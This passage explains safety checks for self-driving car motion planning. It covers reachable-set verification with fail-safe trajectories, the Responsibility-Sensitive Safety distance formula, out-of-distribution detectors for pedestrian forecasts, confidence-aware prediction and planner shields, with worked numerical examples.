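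The sets grow quickly, so a plan several seconds long would often cross one. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, therefore verify only the beginning of each plan, followed by an emergency manoeuvre:

1. The planner proposes a trajectory based on the most likely forecast.
2. The software computes the reachable sets and finds the last point on the trajectory from which the car can still escape.
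3. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that avoids every set and ends in a safe state, such as a standstill.
4. If it finds one, the car follows the proposal. If not, the car carries out the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle.

The old fail-safe trajectory is still safe because the old sets contained everything the agents could have done since. The car therefore always has a verified fail-safe trajectory if it had one at the start.

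Consider the pedestrian standing at the kerb as the car approaches at 10 metres per second. The car's centre will pass 2 metres from her, so its side will pass about 1 metre from her. Koschi, Pek and colleagues, in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, model a pedestrian as a disc with a radius of 0.35 metres, a top speed of 2 metres per second and a maximum acceleration of 0.6 metres per second squared. In an example, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, assume an acceleration of 2. The choice makes a large difference to how far she could get:

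| Limits | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 2 m/s, acceleration 0.6 m/s² | 0.3 m | 1.2 m | 2.7 m |
| Speed 2 m/s, acceleration 2 m/s² | 1.0 m | 3.0 m | 5.0 m |
| Speed 2 m/s, any acceleration | 2.0 m | 4.0 m | 6.0 m |

She only has to move 0.65 metres to touch the car's path, so from 30 metres away the car can't verify a plan to drive straight past her. But it doesn't have to brake yet. Pek and Althoff allow 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond and limit braking to 4 metres per second squared, so the car needs 15.5 metres and 2.8 seconds to stop. With the lower acceleration, she can cover 2.35 metres in that time, and her radius adds 0.35 metres, so the car has to stop 2.7 metres short of her. It can therefore hold its speed until it is about 18 metres from her.

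At that point the car has to brake or find another safe plan, such as moving 1 metre towards the centre line. If it moves over, a car 5 metres long would be completely past the pedestrian 2.3 seconds later. She can cover 1.6 metres in that time but would need to cover 1.65 to touch it. With the higher acceleration she could cover 3.6 metres, so the car would have to slow down for her and for everyone else standing at a kerb.

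Koschi and colleagues avoid this by adding traffic law. Their software assumes that a pedestrian stays off the road outside crossings until she can no longer stop before the kerb. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second needs 1.6 metres to stop, so if she is closer to the kerb than that, the set of positions she might reach extends onto the road. If she walks further into the road than she needed to stop, the set becomes a corridor straight across.

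For the woman standing still, the set ends at the kerb and the car passes at full speed. If she steps out when it is 10 metres away, the software extends the set too late for the car to stop. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call this guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other people behave lawfully. It is weaker than a guarantee to keep 1.5 metres from everyone, and it doesn't protect a child who runs after a ball. Koschi and colleagues suggest dropping the legal assumptions for a child playing beside the road, but then the software has to recognise the child, and it can make mistakes just as a predictor can.

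The physical limits also rest on assumptions about how people move. In tests, the sets contained every recorded position of 11 pedestrians tracked from a moving car and 389 in a street scene in Zurich. Even if those 389 are typical, that result is compatible with up to 0.8% of people exceeding the limits. The tests covered only walking. The software raises the limit when it measures a higher speed, but it can't do so until someone has started to run.

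Pek and Althoff report 127 experiments with a real BMW, all without a collision. In one, the car stopped in front of a foam vehicle even though they had deliberately used a planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. In another, the car swerved around a foam pedestrian whose movements they simulated.

To find out how often the check would intervene needlessly, they ran it on recordings of a human driving between two BMW sites near Munich. They analysed the drive with the most interventions, in which 101 of 6,157 checks failed:

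| Reason for the failed check | Number | Pek and Althoff's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| Very uncertain measurements | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Justified |
| Software lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | Needless |
| Solver failed to find an existing safe trajectory | 14 | Needless |
| Vehicle ahead drove off the map | 7 | Needless |

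The 54 needless failures total about 12 seconds in a drive of roughly 23 minutes. The longest lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. This is a modest disruption, although it would be larger if we also counted the uncertain measurements as needless. Most of the needless failures came from missing rules and solver errors, which engineers can fix. But the recorded driver was a person, and a planner with a poor forecast might propose more plans that fail the check.

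The method also depends on the car's speed, because the check helps only if the car still has room to avoid a collision. In one of Koschi and colleagues' simulations, a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light. At 13.8 metres per second the car can avoid her only by swerving into the next lane, but at 12.5 it can brake in time.

It also can't protect someone the car hasn't detected. Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) extends the sets to road users who might be hidden, for example behind a parked van, but not to a person in plain view whom the perception software misses.

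### A formula for keeping distance

A simpler check replaces the sets with rules about distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. In plain language, its five rules are not to hit anyone from behind, not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on right of way, to be careful where visibility is limited, and to avoid an accident whenever possible without causing another.

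For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if this is negative. Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes at only *b*, while the front car brakes at *B* from the start.

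Suppose both cars travel at 13 metres per second, the response time is half a second, *a* is 2 metres per second squared, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8. The distance is then

6.5 + 0.25 + 24.5 − 10.6 ≈ 20.7 metres.

If the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must brake at 4 metres per second squared or more once its response time is over, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear car following this rule never hits the front car, because every dangerous period starts from a safe distance and ends either at a safe distance or at a standstill.

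The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than *B*. If engineers assume that the front car brakes at no more than 6, the required gap shrinks to 17.2 metres, but if it then brakes at 8, the rear car can hit it at about 5 metres per second. Setting no limit on *B* means treating the front car as if it had already stopped, which raises the gap to 31 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this does not allow traffic to flow normally, and they want regulators to set the values.

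RSS gives the pedestrian at the kerb very little space. On a residential street, the formula assumes that she will respond within half a second and then stop, moving at most 0.5 metres. The car's side passes 1 metre away, so the car doesn't have to slow down. If she is looking at her phone and keeps walking, that assumption is false. The car must still avoid her if it can, using a simple forecast in which she keeps moving as she is now.

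*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the proof requires every road user, not only the ego vehicle, to follow the RSS principles. Pek and Althoff object to RSS for this reason. Their own guarantee also assumes lawful behaviour, but once someone breaks a rule, their software no longer assumes that person will obey it.

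RSS does not need a neural network to forecast what others will do, so its mistakes are largely independent of the predictor's. It still needs correct positions and speeds, and a car that keeps a large gap may brake often in dense traffic, because each time someone cuts in, the gap becomes too small and the rule requires braking. In the Munich recordings, the human driver's following distance caused more than half of the failures that Pek and Althoff considered justified, which suggests how much this could matter.

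### Detecting that the forecast is failing

A planner that uses reachable sets is cautious all the time, even though most forecasts are good. Another approach is to use the forecast until something suggests it is unreliable, then switch to a cautious controller.

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) trains several small networks to forecast the same pedestrian's position. Their forecasts usually differ more when the pedestrian's behaviour is unfamiliar, so a detector measures the spread between them and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction sets that threshold from the spread on calibration data. The planner normally avoids the average of the forecast positions, but after an alarm it avoids everywhere the pedestrian could reach at top speed.

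The simulations included 20 runs with pedestrians who behaved as in the recordings and 20 with pedestrians who, after 1.3 seconds, ran straight at the car to force a collision. The switching planner never hit anyone and passed the ordinary pedestrian in 60% of runs. A planner that always used the forecast passed in 70%, but hit the pedestrian who ran at the car. Lindemann and colleagues' planner passed in 60% but also failed to avoid that pedestrian, because its circles were based on forecast errors for ordinary pedestrians. A planner that always used reachable sets avoided everyone but consistently failed to reach its goal.

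Twenty runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 14%, so the detector's error rates are more informative. It flagged unusual behaviour 91.3% of the time and raised a false alarm 4.4% of the time. With the larger predictor Trajectron++, it flagged 211 of 230 unusual trajectories, but also 869 of 6,230 normal ones, or 13.9%. The threshold allowed false alarms at about 4% of individual steps, and a single alarm was enough to flag a whole trajectory.

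A false alarm rate of 13.9% is a serious problem if unusual behaviour is rare. If one pedestrian in 1,000 behaves unusually, the detector raises about 150 false alarms for every real one. Each false alarm hands the car to a controller that rarely gets past a pedestrian. The guarantee also covers only false alarms. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using normal behaviour, so it can't limit how often the networks agree on a wrong forecast. The networks learned from the same recordings, so they may well make the same mistakes.

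Newer detectors watch the forecast errors directly. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, start from CUSUM, a classical method for detecting a change in a stream of measurements. In a simple version, the detector keeps a running total *S* and updates it with each new error *e*:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + e − k),

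where *k* is an allowance for ordinary errors. The alarm sounds when *S* passes a threshold. With an allowance of 0.5 metres and a threshold of 2 metres, errors of 0.3 metres keep the total at zero, and a single error of 1.5 metres raises it to 1 before it falls again. Three errors of 1.3 metres in a row raise it to 2.4 and trigger the alarm. If the software checks twice a second, that takes up to 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 13 metres per second covers almost 20 metres. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

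Guo and Su found that ordinary forecast errors often alternate between a low range and a high range as driving conditions change. For example, errors might be low on a straight road and high at junctions. A single threshold would either trigger an alarm at every junction or miss real failures on straight roads, so their method identifies which range applies and adjusts the threshold. They report faster detection and fewer false alarms on large datasets of recorded driving.

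Guo and Su's later paper, *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), gives a reason to monitor a predictor's errors rather than its stated uncertainty. Forecasts can fail silently, which means they still look plausible and the reported uncertainty doesn't rise. The paper's method needs no detailed description of what failure will look like, and it has provable limits on false alarms and delay. It detected changes faster on three sets of real driving data. However, an error-based detector can sound an alarm only after some forecasts have been wrong, which is too late if a pedestrian steps out without warning 10 metres ahead.

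The fallback also has to be safe when the alarm sounds. Zheng and colleagues describe its usual goal as a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop on the hard shoulder, and the car needs a safe route to get there. The fallback in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes software that verifies recovery manoeuvres before the car carries them out. If none passes, the car brakes without the same assurance as a verified manoeuvre. Pek and Althoff avoid this problem by verifying the emergency manoeuvre before the car needs it.

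### Losing confidence, and shielding the planner

A predictor can also respond to its own failures by making vaguer forecasts. Jaime Fisac, David Fridovich-Keil and colleagues developed this idea, confidence-aware prediction, between 2018 and 2020 and demonstrated it with a drone flying around a walking person. Their model assumes that people usually choose actions that bring them closer to a goal, with probability

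P(action) ∝ e^(βQ),

where *Q* measures how well the action serves the goal and *β* is the predictor's confidence in the model. A high *β* means that the person will almost certainly take the best action. If *β* is zero, every action is equally likely. The predictor updates its belief about *β* after each step the person takes.

Suppose a pedestrian is walking along the pavement towards a bus stop. At each step she can continue, turn towards the road or turn away from it. Continuing has a *Q* of 0 and turning either way has a *Q* of −1. The predictor starts with a 95% belief that *β* is 4 and a 5% belief that it is 0.

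| Steps she has taken towards the road | Belief that *β* is 0 | Forecast probability that her next step is towards the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3% |
| One | 50% | 17% |
| Two | 95% | 32% |

After the pedestrian takes two unexpected steps, the forecast has spread out in all directions and the planner gives her more room. The forecast narrows again if she goes back to walking towards the bus stop, so the car is cautious mainly when the model fits badly. But the correction happens inside the predictor, so the forecast can only spread over actions the model already includes. If running isn't one of them, the forecast gives it no probability, even when confidence in the model is zero. There is also no warning if a pedestrian behaves exactly as expected until she steps out.

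A shield instead removes unsafe actions from the planner's options before the planner chooses. Sheng and colleagues build one from prediction regions that adaptive conformal prediction resizes during the drive. Their planner searches by simulating many possible sequences of moves, and the shield checks the moves during the search.

In one worked example, a robot on a grid must stay 2 units from a pedestrian. The region around her forecast position has a radius of 0.74 for the next step, so the shield forbids any position within 2.74 units of that forecast. Each move takes the robot one cell forward with a probability of 10% and two cells with a probability of 90%. If one cell forward is 2.79 units from the forecast position and two cells forward is only 1.84, the shield removes the move. It would do the same if the dangerous outcome had only a 10% chance, because every possible outcome must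 be safe. This prevents the search from choosing a dangerous move when a few simulations of it happen to go well.

Sheng and colleagues tested the shield with recorded pedestrian movements and up to hundreds of agents, and report that it met its target safety rate. But the regions come from the predictor, and if one is too small, the shield permits the planner's bad move. A shield therefore protects against planning mistakes but only partly against forecasting mistakes.

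### What the proof depends on now

With a checker based on reachable sets, the safety proof no longer depends on the 95% coverage figure. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, place their checker between the planner and the controls. It needs only the planned trajectory and the list of detected obstacles. They argue that engineers then have to certify only the checker, whose prototype modules are a few thousand lines of code, and can replace the planner at any time. The same applies to a predictor or a joint planner, since the checker doesn't use their forecasts. In the 2020 experiments on legal safety, the car carried out only safe trajectories even when its planner was unaware of other traffic.

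This would remove much of the testing burden. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that showing a fatality rate of one in a billion hours through test driving alone would take about 30 billion miles, and that any change to the planning software would restart the count. A proof about the checker still holds after such a change.

The contract between modules now has different assumptions. For a plan that the checker accepts, the bound is roughly

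The probability of a collision the car could have prevented is at most the sum of the probabilities that the car misses or misplaces an agent, that an agent exceeds the assumed limits, and that the car brakes or steers worse than assumed.

The safety check no longer uses the forecast. A poor forecast leads to plans that the checker often rejects, so it mainly affects comfort and progress. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, similarly describes RSS as a way to break safety down into concrete conditions that engineers can check.

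The checker and the predictor usually read the same object list, so an error in that list can defeat both. Suppose the predictor makes a dangerous mistake in one drive in 1,000, and the checker fails to catch a dangerous plan in one drive in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both happen in one drive in a million. If perception misses someone in one drive in 5,000 and this defeats both, the combined rate is at least 200 times higher. Wrong labels can also defeat both. In Tempe, Uber's software assumed that an object of class "other" would stay still, and a checker that used the same assumption would not have marked the space in front of the car as reachable. Giving the checker a separate sensor system, such as the emergency braking built into Uber's Volvo, would reduce these shared failures.

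A checker that keeps rejecting plans makes the car brake hard, which is uncomfortable and also unsafe, because drivers behind may hit it. False alarms also put pressure on engineers to weaken the safeguard, as Uber did when it delayed emergency braking by one second in its test cars.
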